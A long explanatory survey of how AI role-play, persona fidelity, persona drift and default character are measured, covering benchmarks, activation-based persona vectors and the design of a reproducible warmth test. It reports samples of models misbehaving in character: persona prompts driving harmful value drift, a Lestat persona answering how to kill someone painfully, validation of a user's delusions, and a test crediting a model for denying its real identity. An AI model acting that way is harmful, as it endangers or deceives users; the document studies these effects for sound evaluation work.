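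A high average on CharacterBench doesn't always mean that a model plays its character faithfully. One of the benchmark's morality dimensions gives a model credit for staying moral when the profile describes an immoral character, so a model that plays a villain convincingly loses points. A developer may reasonably want models to stay moral, but most of the other dimensions reward a model for keeping to its role.

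Test results also depend on which characters are chosen. Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found in *FURINA* that every model they tested played established characters better than newly invented ones. A model may have been trained on thousands of pages about Sherlock Holmes, so playing him well is weak evidence that it could play a character described only in a short profile. They also found that reasoning before a reply improved models' role-playing but led them to hallucinate more.

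### From interviews to simulated users

Earlier benchmarks mostly tested whether a model behaved consistently with a description. InCharacter (2024) used psychologist-style interviews with characters to test whether the intended personality came through. PersonaGym (2025) tested models with assigned personas more generally. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2026) places both in this tradition.

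A more recent benchmark, PALATE, also evaluates whether a particular user would enjoy the conversation. Its developers, Zhu, Du and colleagues (2026), object in *Beyond Borrowed Histories* that most benchmarks make a model continue a conversation that someone else wrote. They rewrote the character's side of five long conversations to be better or worse, then had four models continue them. Better histories raised the models' average score by about 0.21 on a five-point scale, and worse ones lowered it by about 0.13. The scores therefore partly measure the quality of the history, though the ranking of models may not change, since they all get the same one.

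PALATE simulates the user to avoid borrowed histories. Five volunteers chatted with characters and rated the replies over about 1,000 turns each. The researchers trained one copy of a Qwen model on each volunteer's messages. When a judge had to pick the real message from a pair, it chose the trained model's imitation 56% of the time, close to the 50% expected if it couldn't tell them apart. When a general model wrote the imitation using a written profile of the volunteer, the judge chose it only 24% of the time.

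Each simulated user then talked twice to each of 16 models playing ten characters, which made 1,600 conversations. GPT-5.5 scored single replies, whole conversations and each user's likely satisfaction, all from 1 to 5. Some of the results were:

| Model | Single replies | Whole conversations | User 1 | User 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4.73 | 4.18 | 4.18 | 3.43 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.57 | 4.32 | 4.04 | 3.53 |
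| Qwen3-Max | 4.28 | 3.42 | 4.37 | 2.83 |
| MiniMax M2-her | 3.30 | 2.80 | 3.31 | 2.75 |

Qwen3-Max ranked first of the 16 models for user 1 and 13th for user 4, so one overall ranking would mislead at least one of them. MiniMax M2-her, a model built for role-play, ranked 14th overall. CharacterBench had also found that the best general models beat specialised ones, which suggests that playing a character depends heavily on general ability.

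### Adopting a name and adopting its values

Playing a character can also change what a model will do. Berczi and colleagues' Voldemort personas gave the same name but different advice about critical journalists. Their tool, Personascope, measures persona adoption and changes in values separately. It runs 30 test items on each combination of model, persona and method of inducing the persona, and reports two scores from 0 to 1. *Persona-adoption depth* measures how fully the model speaks as the character and how well it stays in character under pressure. *Value drift* measures how far the model's behaviour shifts on questions that involve values.

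For Voldemort in GPT-4.1, the scores depended strongly on the method:

| How the model got the persona | Adoption depth | Value drift |
|---|---|---|
| 32 examples in the conversation | 0.48 | 0.09 |
| Fine-tuning tied to a tag in the prompt | 0.59 | 0.09 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| System prompt | 0.99 | 0.64 |

A second judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, gave almost the same depths and measured a drift of 0.58 for the system prompt. Changing the wording of that prompt had a larger effect than changing the judge. The prompt "You are Lord Voldemort", with no instruction to answer in character, still produced a depth of 0.85, but the drift fell to 0.18.

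Despite its name, value drift mainly detects movement towards harm, because five of its six components concern refusals and harmful or misaligned answers. A Marie Curie persona showed almost no drift even though the model adopted it deeply. A persona that made a chatty model terse, or a cautious one decisive, could also score near zero despite greatly changing the model's behaviour.

Greater depth is not always better, either. One item is a request for the model to step out of any character and say who it really is, and the model gets credit for still claiming to be the persona. That behavior may suit a novelist testing dialogue, but it would be a serious fault in a companion app whose user sincerely wants to know.

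### The same persona in different tasks

A model might play a character well in an interview but not in an essay. In *Are Economists Always More Introverted?*, Reusens, Baesens and Jurgens (2025) gave five open models personas defined by happiness, occupation, personality or politics. Each model answered surveys, wrote essays and social media posts, answered single questions and held short conversations. The researchers ran each task five times. GPT-4o labelled the traits in the open-ended replies, and its labels matched the researchers' own fairly well (a kappa of 0.68 on 100 examples).

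They measured consistency by *entropy*, which is 0 if every reply gets the same label and 1 if the labels are spread evenly:

H = −Σ P(x) log P(x) / log n

P(x) is the share of replies with label x, and n is the number of possible labels. If a judge labels nine of ten replies happy and one sad, H is about 0.47, while an even split gives 1.

For the largest model, Llama 3.3 70B, average entropy on the assigned trait was 0.07 for happiness, 0.23 for occupation, 0.27 for personality and 0.40 for politics. The value for politics may exaggerate the inconsistency, because the researchers treated neutral replies as if they were spread evenly over the labels, and a question about favourite music gives a model playing a socialist little chance to express political views.

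Models were most consistent in surveys, essays and social media posts. In single questions and conversations, traits specified in the persona were not significantly more consistent than unspecified traits. A company that checks a persona with a questionnaire could therefore overestimate how clearly the persona will come across in chat.

Personas also changed traits they didn't specify. In Qwen 2.5 32B, which the researchers considered representative, the economist persona came across as introverted and every other occupation as extraverted. Sad personas seemed less conscientious than happy ones. Where neither the persona nor a stereotype determined a trait, models tended to be happy, agreeable, conscientious and open.

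A model that is agreeable by default could pass a test of an agreeable persona while ignoring the instruction to play one. An antagonistic persona is a better test of acting, and the models played it less consistently.

### What a role does to the rest of the answer

People often assign a model a role, such as cardiologist, to get better work from it. Ji and colleagues tested the effect by taking real requests that included a role and writing a second version of each without it. Both versions had the same task and checkable constraints, such as ending with a set phrase or writing exactly eight sentences. Eight models answered both versions, then continued for up to five turns with a simulated user.

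The role raised scores for depth of expert content by 8 to 20% of the scale in six models, but hardly changed them in Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B. In one example, a user asked for Python code to predict sepsis in patients with brain and spinal injuries. Adding "as a data scientist" led the model to warn that the usual fluids could be dangerous after a brain injury, and the depth score rose from 1.0 to 4.2 out of 5.

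All eight models became worse at following the constraints. The share of responses that met every constraint fell by 17 percentage points in Claude Sonnet 4.6, 29 in Gemini 3 Flash (from 89% to 60%) and 30 in Llama 3.3 70B. A program checked the constraints, so the drop can't be due to a judge's taste, and it remained after adjusting for length.

The gains in depth also remained after adjusting for length and when a different judge did the scoring. Models with a role made more unsupported claims, such as invented statistics, but apparently this was because they wrote more. Whether a role improved factual correctness depended on the judge.

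A benchmark that scores only fidelity would miss both effects. A company that gives its support bot a cheerful persona should also check that the bot still follows its other instructions.

### Whether judges can assess role-play

All of these studies rely to some extent on model judges, and judging a character may be harder than judging warmth. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *PersonaEval*, argue that a judge should at least be able to tell who is speaking. In most of their items, the judge reads two lines of dialogue from a novel or screenplay and picks the second speaker from four candidates. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was right 68.8% of the time, compared with 90.8% for people.

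In one item, Harry Potter wonders why Ron doesn't understand him, and the reply calls Harry obsessed. A later version of Gemini 2.5 Pro chose Hermione as the speaker because of the reply's measured style and missed the clue that Harry was talking to Ron.

The gap between models and people is hard to interpret because they answered different samples. The researchers kept 28,565 items from a pool of over 110,000, discarding very short lines and items that were easy for another model, Qwen-max. If Gemini had got every discarded item right, its accuracy on the whole pool would have been about 92%. The people saw only items that DeepSeek-R1 had answered wrongly with high confidence, so their score is impressive.

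PersonaEval's task also differs from judging a role-play benchmark, where the judge already knows which character the model is playing and has to decide how well it plays that character. PersonaEval is good evidence that judges in 2025 could misread dialogue, but it doesn't give an error rate for role-play scores. Reasoning models did better than others, so current judges may have improved.

PALATE tested whether a judge would put pairs of replies in the same order as its volunteers did. Each pair came from a single conversation, and the volunteer had rated the two replies differently. With a general rubric for role-play quality, the judge agreed with the volunteers 48% of the time, or 51% if it also saw the user's next message. Guessing would give 50%. Agreement rose to 61% when the judge saw the next message and used a rubric built from that volunteer's earlier ratings.

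Agreement varied widely around that average. It was 71% and 74% for two volunteers but only 53% to 54% for the other three. Five people are too few to show how well personal rubrics would work for everyone. The general rubric may still separate good models from bad ones, since replies within one conversation are often similar. A user can also enjoy a reply that is wrong for the character, so a rubric that fails to predict satisfaction may still measure fidelity.

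Other checks have been more favourable. In *From Facts to Insights* (2026), GPT-5.1's scores correlated at 0.82 and 0.84 with those of two annotators, whose scores correlated at 0.88 with each other. *EvolvingWorld* (2026) reports that a judge agreed with the majority of three people in 90% to 100% of comparisons, depending on the aspect of character. Some of those comparisons were between models of very different strength, such as Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-4o, which makes agreement easier.

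Agreement also varies within a single study. In *Persistent Personas?* (2025), a judge and one of the researchers had a kappa of only 0.44 on how well models followed role-specific instructions. Ji and colleagues' judge agreed well with people on expert depth and on whether a reply reflected the role's perspective, but poorly on tone and stylistic consistency.

### What role-play scores say about default character

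Even with a perfect judge, these tests measure how well a model follows a description. A model may play a miser, a saint and a pirate convincingly, but its score doesn't indicate which of them, if any, it resembles in its ordinary replies. CharacterBench averages over thousands of characters, so its total score reflects little of what is peculiar to each one.

Two models with very different default characters, such as one blunt and one effusive, could therefore get the same role-play score. A developer could also make a model's ordinary replies much colder without affecting how well it plays the baker.

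A low score can be more informative, but it may reflect either limited ability or a tendency to keep the assistant's usual manner. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached an adoption depth of 0.35 with a system prompt, compared with 0.96 for Llama 3.3 70B. Berczi and colleagues found that Claude rarely refused questions about its identity but kept more of its usual assistant manner when answering, which they tentatively attribute to Anthropic's character training. In PALATE, an older Llama model trained for role-play scored lowest, and limited ability is a likelier explanation there. To tell the two explanations apart, a tester could ask the model to write the character's lines in a story, where it can show the skill without claiming to be the character.

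Role-play data can still provide clues to a model's default character if the tester looks at traits the personas don't specify. If a model is cheerful as a pilot, a nurse and an economist, and none of the profiles mentions mood, the cheerfulness may be the model's own, or it may come from a stereotype about people with jobs. Running the same prompts without a persona, as Ji and colleagues did for task performance, would measure the default directly and show how much each role changes it.

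## Tracking persona across long conversations and inside the model

Many tests of character score one reply or a short exchange, so they can't detect *persona drift*, a gradual change in a model's persona during a conversation. The village baker might scorn bread machines in his first reply and recommend one in his thirtieth, but he would still get full marks on a test that covered only the first. Averaging scores over the whole conversation can also hide drift, because a model that scores 5 in the first half and 1 in the second has the same average as one that scores 3 throughout.

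### Asking the same question again

A tester can measure drift by repeating a question at set points:

1. Choose a probe question that the persona and the ordinary assistant would answer differently, such as "Should I buy a bread machine?"
2. Run a conversation and save a copy of it every five turns.
3. Ask the probe question in each copy, score the answer and discard the copy. The main conversation goes on without the question, which might otherwise remind the model of its role.
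4. Do the same with other conversations, and with the same model without the persona.
5. Average the scores at each point and fit a straight line through them. Its slope is the drift per turn.

The score can come from a rubric or from a measure of similarity. *SPASM* (2026), which describes a method for simulating conversations, uses similarity. It puts fixed questions to a simulated person before and during a conversation, for example "What motivates you at this stage of your life?" Software turns each answer into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Drift at turn t is the cosine distance between that turn's embedding, eₜ, and the embedding of the original answer, e₀:

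driftₜ = 1 − cos(eₜ, e₀)

Suppose a tester tries both methods on the baker, with a rubric from 0 to 5, and gets these averages:

| Turns before the question | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric score with the persona | 4.6 | 4.2 | 3.9 | 3.1 | 2.7 |
| Rubric score without it | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Similarity to an opening answer | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.70 |

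With s for the score and bars for averages, the slope of the first row is:

b = Σ(t − t̄)(s − s̄) / Σ(t − t̄)² = −24.5 / 250 ≈ −0.10

The baker persona's score falls by about one point every ten turns. The scores without the persona hardly change, so the gap between the two rows shrinks from 3.5 to 1.5, a 57% drop in the persona's effect.

The similarity starts at 0.88 because the tester compared two separate opening answers, which differ by chance. Only the fall below 0.88 is evidence of drift. Similarity also can't show whether a change matters, since the baker could give a new reason for hating bread machines and still be in character.

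A slope may not show when the change happened. If the scores had been 4.6, 2.7, 2.7, 2.7 and 2.7, the slope would be about −0.08, slightly gentler than for the gradual decline above, although the persona collapsed within five turns. *SPASM* therefore measures total drift over the conversation as the area under the drift curve. If drift is measured in points lost, the area is about 18 for the gradual decline and 33 for the sudden one.

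### The first measurements

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, introduced this way of measuring drift. They gave two copies of a chatbot different system prompts, such as "Always reply in French," and had them talk to each other for eight rounds. To test whether a chatbot still followed the French prompt at a given round, they replaced the other chatbot's message with a probe question, such as what to do in London as a tourist, and a short program estimated the probability that the answer was in French. They wrote 100 prompts covering characters, formats, facts and languages, each with its own scoring program, so they didn't need a model judge.

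Over 200 conversations, Llama 2 70B drifted significantly from its instructions within eight rounds. It also began to follow the instructions of the chatbot it was talking to, which it could only have picked up from that chatbot's messages. For example, a model talking to a cheerful partner may become more cheerful.

Li and colleagues suspected that the system prompt was losing influence. When a model computes the next token, it gives each earlier token a weight, called *attention*. In a smaller Llama model, the share of attention going to the system prompt stayed roughly level within each reply but dropped sharply from one turn to the next. Attention to the prompt and adherence to it declined together, which doesn't prove that one caused the other. Better evidence came from artificially raising attention to the system prompt, which made the model follow it more steadily and reduced performance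 less than two alternative remedies did. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) suggests that sycophancy may add to the problem, because training rewards models for giving the replies that the context leads people to expect.

A conversation between two chatbots may also be a poor substitute for one with a person. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) discusses the idea that, without a human partner, a model's character settles into whatever manner its training reinforced most. If so, some of the drift in such experiments comes from the choice of partner as well as the length of the conversation.

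### A hundred rounds in character

*Persistent Personas?* (December 2025) avoids this problem by taking the user's messages from fixed lists. The researchers tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and six open models from the Gemma, Qwen and Nemotron families, with 4 to 49 billion parameters. Each model played eight fictional characters, including the vampire Lestat and the computer HAL 9000, and was tested without a persona.

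Each dialogue lasted more than 100 rounds. In persona-centred dialogues, the user interviewed the character with questions such as "What is your favorite book or author?" In task-centred dialogues, the user made requests that real people had sent to chatbots, such as asking for a shortbread recipe or a four-day plan for Lyon. Using two shuffled versions of each list of questions or requests brought the total to 36 dialogues per model.

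The researchers then cut each dialogue at ten evenly spaced points, from no dialogue to the full length, and placed the text up to each point before every item of several standard tests. A model playing Lestat might therefore get the same question as its first message or after 100 rounds of conversation. This way, one dialogue can be reused for thousands of test items, and almost any single-reply test can be used to measure drift.

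The results depended on the kind of dialogue:

| Measure | After persona-centred dialogue | After task-centred dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity to the character during the dialogue | Significantly lower only in the final rounds | Significantly lower from about round 7, with no recovery |
| Answers to questions about the character | Worse | Worse |
| Answers to general requests | Better, approaching the no-persona level | Better at first, then declining |
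| Refusals of harmful requests | More | More |
| Refusals of harmless requests | More | Fewer |

Most of these changes brought the models closer to how they behaved without a persona. The characters' Big Five profiles moved away from their reference profiles and towards the model's own. Some apparent improvements were part of the same process. Early on, Gemma 3 27B, playing Lestat, eagerly answered a question about how to kill someone painfully. After 102 rounds it refused, which was safer but happened because it no longer behaved like Lestat.

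The researchers measured the loss with software that finds word combinations typical of one set of texts and not another. Replies in the role of Gaston, the vain hunter from *Beauty and the Beast*, contained "Gaston" together with "fights", while replies without a persona contained "As an AI". After the full dialogues, the software found 41% fewer word combinations that distinguished the two sets of replies (95% confidence interval 36.5–45.7%).

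The 41% figure shows that replies with and without a persona became much harder to tell apart. It doesn't mean that the characters were 41% less faithful, because it counts distinguishing patterns and gives a lost catchphrase the same weight as a lost habit that had affected every sentence.

Every dialogue fitted comfortably within the models' context windows, so they hadn't run out of room for the instructions. Larger models drifted less, and each step up a three-level scale of model size reduced the loss on questions about the character by about 18 percentage points, though even Gemini's loss was significant.

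The full dialogues were longer than 99.99% of those in WildChat, the collection of real conversations, so the 41% figure applies to an extreme case. The loss of fidelity by round 7 matters more in practice. But the task-centred dialogues also jumped between unrelated subjects, such as a Haitian dictator and ways of making money without effort, so a model that tutors one pupil on fractions for an hour might stay in character for longer.

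### Character in tool-using loops

A model's character may weaken when it works as an *agent*, using tools and reading their results until it finishes a task, even if that character is stable in chat. In 2026 researchers tested small models that Maiya and colleagues had trained to take on characters such as sarcastic or loving. They ran ten of the 11 characters in a loop that ended when the model sent an email, then gave the text of the emails to the classifier that had recognised the characters in chat.

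On chat replies they reproduced the original result closely, with F1 scores of 0.86 to 0.94. On the emails the scores fell to between 0.29 and 0.55, and the size of the drop varied a lot between characters. Models without the training scored near chance (about 0.09 with 11 characters), so the training still had some effect.

A commenter suggested that the loop may not be the only cause, because a model may suppress its character when it writes an email without having lost the trait. Asking for emails in ordinary chat would be the obvious test, but the commenter noted that the model usually writes those on the user's behalf, which gives it another reason to drop its own manner. The classifier could also contribute, since it was trained on chat replies and might miss sarcasm that a human reader would notice in an email.

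*ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied default character in real work sessions instead. Volunteers donated 57 long sessions with the programming agents Claude Code and Codex. The researchers copied each session at several points, asked the copies questions such as "What's your favorite programming language?", and then discarded them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how closely it kept to the usual assistant manner. "I don't have preferences" would score high, while committing to Python scored 0.

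Any long text might change a model's answers, so they also asked the questions after meaningless filler of the same length and turn structure. The drift gap is:

Δ = average score after filler − average score after the real session

In the main experiment, 23 models continued from copies of one session of 1,242 user turns. Seventeen had a gap of at least 0.30, and Claude Haiku 4.5's was 0.83. The gap disappeared for factual questions such as 7 times 8. In later tests in September 2026, Claude Opus 5 had a gap of 1.20 and GPT-6 had almost none.

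Across the full set of sessions, the gap was present at the first measurement and then shrank slightly, so a straight-line slope would not have shown it. *Compaction*, in which the software replaces earlier parts of a session with a summary, made almost no difference. Pieces of unrelated sessions had about the same effect as the real session, so being in the middle of technical work seems to matter more than anything that happened in a particular session.

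The size of the effect is much less certain. Over all 57 sessions, Claude Sonnet 5's average gap was only 0.17, and five judges disagreed on whether it was positive or negative. They ranked the models more consistently. Response length, which can be measured without a judge, also changed. When asked for a single command and nothing else, four Claude models typically wrote 1.5 to 10 times as much after real sessions as after filler.

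Calling the change "drift" also implies a judgement. Under the rubric, a stated preference counts as a departure from the assistant's manner, but a developer who wants a model to answer such questions directly would see it as an improvement. Ding and colleagues restored high scores by inserting a reminder that the model has no aesthetic preferences, which is close to telling it the answer. Even reminders about unit conversion had some effect.

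### Persona vectors

All these methods infer a change from the text. A tester with access to the network can also examine its *activations*, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for every token. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced *persona vectors* in 2025 to measure traits this way. A persona vector is a direction in the space of possible activations along which, for example, flattering and non-flattering replies differ.

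To build one for flattery, a tester would:

1. Write pairs of system prompts, one telling the model to flatter and one telling it not to.
2. Have the model answer the same questions under both. *Persona Matters* (2026) uses 20 questions for each trait.
3. Have a judge score the replies from 0 to 100, and keep only those that clearly follow their prompt. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) keeps a pair if the first reply scores at least 50 for the trait and the second scores less.
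4. Average the activations at one layer, first over the tokens of each reply and then over all the replies of each kind.
5. Subtract one average from the other.

If h(x) is the average activation over reply x, and D⁺ and D⁻ are the sets of flattering and non-flattering replies, the vector is:

v = (1/|D⁺|) Σ h(x) − (1/|D⁻|) Σ h(x)

The first sum runs over D⁺ and the second over D⁻. To measure a new reply, the tester *projects* its average activation onto the vector, which gives its position along that direction:

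p = (h · v) / ‖v‖

Real activations have thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example. Suppose flattering replies average (4, 3) and plain replies average (1, −1). The difference v is then (3, 4), and its length ‖v‖ is 5. A new reply with activation (2, 1) has a projection of (2 × 3 + 1 × 4)/5 = 2. The two averages have projections of 4.8 and −0.2, so the new reply is 44% of the way from the plain average to the flattering one. The tester can repeat this calculation at each turn and plot the results like the rubric scores.

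Researchers check whether a vector affects behaviour by adding it to the activations while the model writes (*steering*). *PERSONA* (2026) reports that, for all but one vector, answers to the Big Five Inventory changed roughly in proportion to the amount of steering. This shows that steering can control questionnaire answers, which are a weak guide to what models do.

In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) tried the method on 53 traits in two open models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. Steering worked best on traits the models don't normally show, such as hyperbole and sycophancy. It hardly changed traits that were already strong, including resourcefulness and the other eight traits related to working as an agent. This is partly a ceiling effect, because a trait that already scores 95 out of 100 can rise by only 5 points.

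gpt-oss-20b refused to write any of the replies that should have shown the "evil" trait, so the researchers could not compute a vector for it by subtraction. They took the vector from a fine-tuned version of the model instead. The traits a safety team most wants to monitor may be the hardest to build vectors for.

### The Assistant Axis

A persona vector measures one trait, but Lu and colleagues wanted to measure how far a model was from its default character overall. They had three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, with 1,200 replies per role. A judge removed replies that didn't play the role, and the researchers averaged the activations for each remaining role. The *Assistant Axis* is the average activation of the model's ordinary replies minus the average of the roles it played fully.

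This axis was close to the main dimension along which the roles differed. Evaluators, reviewers and consultants were near the Assistant end, and bards, ghosts and sea monsters were near the other end. The roles fell in a very similar order along that main dimension in all three models, with correlations above 0.92.

The researchers then followed the models through conversations of up to 15 turns with simulated users, running 100 conversations on each of four subjects. All three models moved well away from their usual range in therapy-like conversations and discussions of AI's own nature, but not when helping with coding or writing. This held whichever of three other models played the user.

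"Drift" may be a misleading word for this movement. The content of the user's latest message predicted 53–77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. A model that responded afresh to each message would produce this pattern, and would seem to drift because the user's messages became steadily more emotional. One conversation is consistent with this explanation: while Qwen was playing a broker of inside information, a run of ordinary how-to questions brought it back to its usual range. It then refused a harmful request about half the time.

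Position on the axis was also somewhat related to harm. Lu and colleagues gave models a role and an innocent question, then followed with a harmful request. The further the first reply was from the Assistant end, the more often the second was harmful, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. But angels and demons were about equally far from the Assistant, and only the demons were particularly harmful, so distance is weak evidence of which persona a model has adopted.

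Steering gives stronger evidence that the axis affects behaviour. When Lu and colleagues stopped activations from falling below the model's typical position on the axis, harmful replies to role-play tricks fell by nearly 60% with no loss on tests of ability. In one conversation, Qwen had told a user with growing delusions, "You are a pioneer of the new kind of mind". With the limit in place, it replied to the same messages with suitable caution.

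### What internal measurements can add

These tools require access to a model's weights, the numbers that define the network, so outsiders can't use them on ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Lu and colleagues tested only open models, none of which was among the most capable or used extended reasoning. Developers can measure their own models, but nobody else can check the results unless the developers publish the weights.

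The measurements also depend on the contrast that defines them. An axis built from characters such as bards and ghosts detects theatrical behaviour well, but a model could become colder or more flattering without moving along it. *Many Are My Names* builds a similar axis from its own role-play prompts and treats it only as a measuring scale, not as the single correct direction for the Assistant.

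In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026), researchers trained 24 traits into separate copies of one small model and measured how each copy's activations shifted. Every pair of shifts pointed in broadly the same direction, even for opposite traits, mostly because fine-tuning of any kind had a common effect that made up about half of each shift. Of six groups of traits that went together in behaviour, only one reappeared in the activations more clearly than chance would explain. A tester who compared a model before and after training but ignored the common effect could mistake the effect of training itself for a change in character.

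Internal measurements still depend on model judges. A judge usually selects the replies that define a persona vector, and often rates whether steering worked. If the judge scores warm replies as flattery, a flattery vector will point partly towards warmth, and a check by the same judge won't reveal the mistake. Zeng and colleagues compared two judges on three traits and found similar trends, which is reassuring, but those traits are only a small part of their list. Ding and colleagues tried steering along one internal axis and couldn't reproduce the drift they had measured in the text.

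A projection takes little compute for each reply, doesn't require a probe question, and can show a change before it is plain in the text. The best evidence that it can give early warning is Lu and colleagues' experiment with harmful requests, in which activations during an innocent first reply partly predicted what the model would do next. But anyone who knew that the model was playing a demon could have made a similar prediction. A stricter test would hide the role, have a judge read the same first replies, and check whether the projection predicted the harmful answers better than the judge did.

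## Designing an evaluation that others can repeat

In June 2026 OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant without changing its name and announced that it was now "more fun to talk to" (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI is making GPT-5.5 Instant 'more fun' to talk to*). Fun is hard to define, so consider a simpler claim, that a model's new version is warmer than its old one. Before seeing any results, a tester who wants others to be able to repeat the test has to decide what warmth means, which prompts to use and how big a difference would matter.

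The US standards agency NIST wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluations "are only beginning to emerge".

### What warmth means and what would refute the claim

Ibrahim and colleagues define a model's warmth as the degree to which its outputs lead users to infer good intentions. That depends on the user's impression, so the tester needs criteria a judge can use to score replies. This evaluation uses the warmth rubric already applied to the flat bread replies. The rubric runs from 0 to 5 and gives no credit for praise or agreement.

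Other people may reasonably define warmth differently. *Measuring what Matters* found that 47.8% of the definitions in the benchmarks it reviewed were contested. It recommends stating both what a definition covers and what it leaves out.

The tester should also score the accuracy of each reply, because a more competent model can seem warmer. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026), raising a model's warmth from minimal to medium increased users' ratings of its warmth by 1.75 points, and raising its competence from minimal to medium increased those same ratings by 1.12 points. OpenAI's June update was meant to make GPT-5.5 Instant both more conversational and better at handling complicated requests, so people might have found it warmer just because it was more useful.

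Another risk is that the old version already scores near the top of the scale. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people rated a chatbot designed to be warm at 5.66 for warmth on average and a neutral one at 4.78, so even the neutral chatbot seemed fairly warm. If the old version averages 4.8 out of 5 in a small trial, the rubric's top grades need stricter criteria before the main test.

Finally, the tester has to say what result would count against the claim. A version that scores 0.02 points higher is technically warmer, but no user would notice. The tester therefore sets a smallest difference worth reporting, here 0.25 points. The tester can set this threshold by showing people pairs of replies and finding how far apart the scores must be before most people agree on which reply is warmer. If the results rule out a gain of 0.25 points or more, the claim fails, even if the new version scored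 slightly higher.

### Choosing and rewording the prompts

The prompts should resemble what people send. The tester could draw 40 messages at random from a public collection of real conversations, ten from each of four topics: personal problems, practical advice, factual questions and coding. Only 17.1% of the benchmarks in *Measuring what Matters* used any random sampling. A tester who writes their own prompts to measure warmth will tend to write sad messages, and could then miss that a model has become warmer towards sad users but colder towards everyone else.

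The tester then writes each prompt in five wordings. "My bread came out flat again. What am I doing wrong?" could become "My loaf didn't rise this time either. Where am I going wrong?" But "I'm so fed up with this stupid bread" would be a different prompt, because it adds an emotion for the model to respond to. Kishore similarly notes that rewording a judge's instructions creates a different instrument if it adds a criterion. Two people should independently check that the five wordings are equivalent.

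One reply to each wording gives 200 replies per version. A longer test could add conversations with a probe question at set turns, but they aren't necessary to support a claim about single replies.

The tester also needs about ten prompts, separate from those in the final test, for trying out the rubric and the code. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes adjusting a test on the same items used for the final results as one of the most common and consequential mistakes. This guidance, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of ten governments' AI bodies, suggests using 70–80% of the items for adjustment and 20–30% for the final test as a starting point.

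Those proportions suit tests of ability, for which the Network wrote the guidance. Testers of ability often keep improving a prompt until it brings out the model's best work. Improving prompts until the model sounds warm would measure how warm it can be, not how warm it usually is. In a test of default character, the rubric may need adjusting, but the prompts should stay as they were drawn.

### Fixing the settings and blinding the judges

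The tester sends each wording to both versions within a few minutes, in random order, and starts a new conversation each time. A server fault or heavy traffic is then more likely to affect both versions equally. The tester leaves temperature and reasoning at their defaults because the claim is about what users normally get. Results from an API may not apply to the app, so the tester has to choose one and limit the conclusion to it.

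Lowering the temperature to reduce noise can increase the variance between questions, which asking the same questions again can't average out. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the example of a true-or-false test where a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions, so the variance between questions is 1/12. At temperature zero, every chance above a half becomes 1 and every chance below it becomes 0. This removes the randomness within each question but triples the variance between questions to 1/4.

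Before the judge scores the replies, software removes model names, gives each reply a random number and mixes the versions together. The judge sees only a prompt and one reply. People who score a sample to check their agreement with the judge, using a measure such as kappa, shouldn't know which version wrote each reply either. A judge may still recognise a version by its style, but blinding stops the label from affecting the score.

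Relying on a single judge is riskier than it may seem. In Messing's analysis of a safety benchmark, differences between the three judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score, while prompt wording alone accounted for less than 0.5%. Using three judges and three wordings cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost of using one of each. A design that cost 120 times as much reduced it by only another 5%.

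Comparing two versions cancels out a judge's general strictness but not its preference for one version's style, which Messing's method doesn't measure. The tester therefore uses judges from three companies and reports each judge's result as well as the average, so readers can see if two judges rate the new version warmer and the third rates it colder.

The judges' instructions can also vary. In Kishore's worked example, asking one judge five times with the same wording gave a reliability of .78, while four calls split between two judges and two wordings gave .88. Kishore simulated all the ratings, so the tutorial's figures illustrate the method and aren't measurements of real judges.

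Two trial runs can show whether the whole procedure works. Comparing the old version with itself should give a difference near zero, and comparing it with a copy told to be warm should give a clear positive difference. If the test can't detect the effect of a direct instruction, a null result for the new version would be very little evidence that its warmth hasn't changed.

### How many prompts and how many replies

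Suppose a trial run shows that some prompts get warmer replies than others, with a variance of 0.16 between prompts. Replies to the same prompt also differ, with a variance of 0.36. This *residual variance* includes chance in generating the reply, the effect of the wording and the judge's inconsistency. The standard error of a version's average score is then:

SE = √(prompt variance / number of prompts + residual variance / total number of replies)

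Each part shrinks only when the tester adds more of the thing it depends on. The same 200 replies can therefore give very different precision:

| Design | Prompt part | Residual part | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 prompts, 20 replies each | 0.16/10 = 0.0160 | 0.36/200 = 0.0018 | 0.133 |
| 40 prompts, 5 replies each | 0.16/40 = 0.0040 | 0.36/200 = 0.0018 | 0.076 |
| 200 prompts, 1 reply each | 0.16/200 = 0.0008 | 0.36/200 = 0.0018 | 0.051 |

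With only ten prompts, even a million replies would leave a standard error of about 0.126 (√0.016). Extra replies would make the tester very sure of how the model answers those ten prompts, but not of how it answers others.

The design with 200 prompts is the most precise, but somebody has to check every prompt and its wordings. With only one reply per prompt, it is also impossible to tell how much of the variation comes from the prompts and how much from chance. The split depends on the task. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), which analysed 12,000 responses about new uses for plastic bottles, chance within a model accounted for 10.56% to 33.70% of the total variance.

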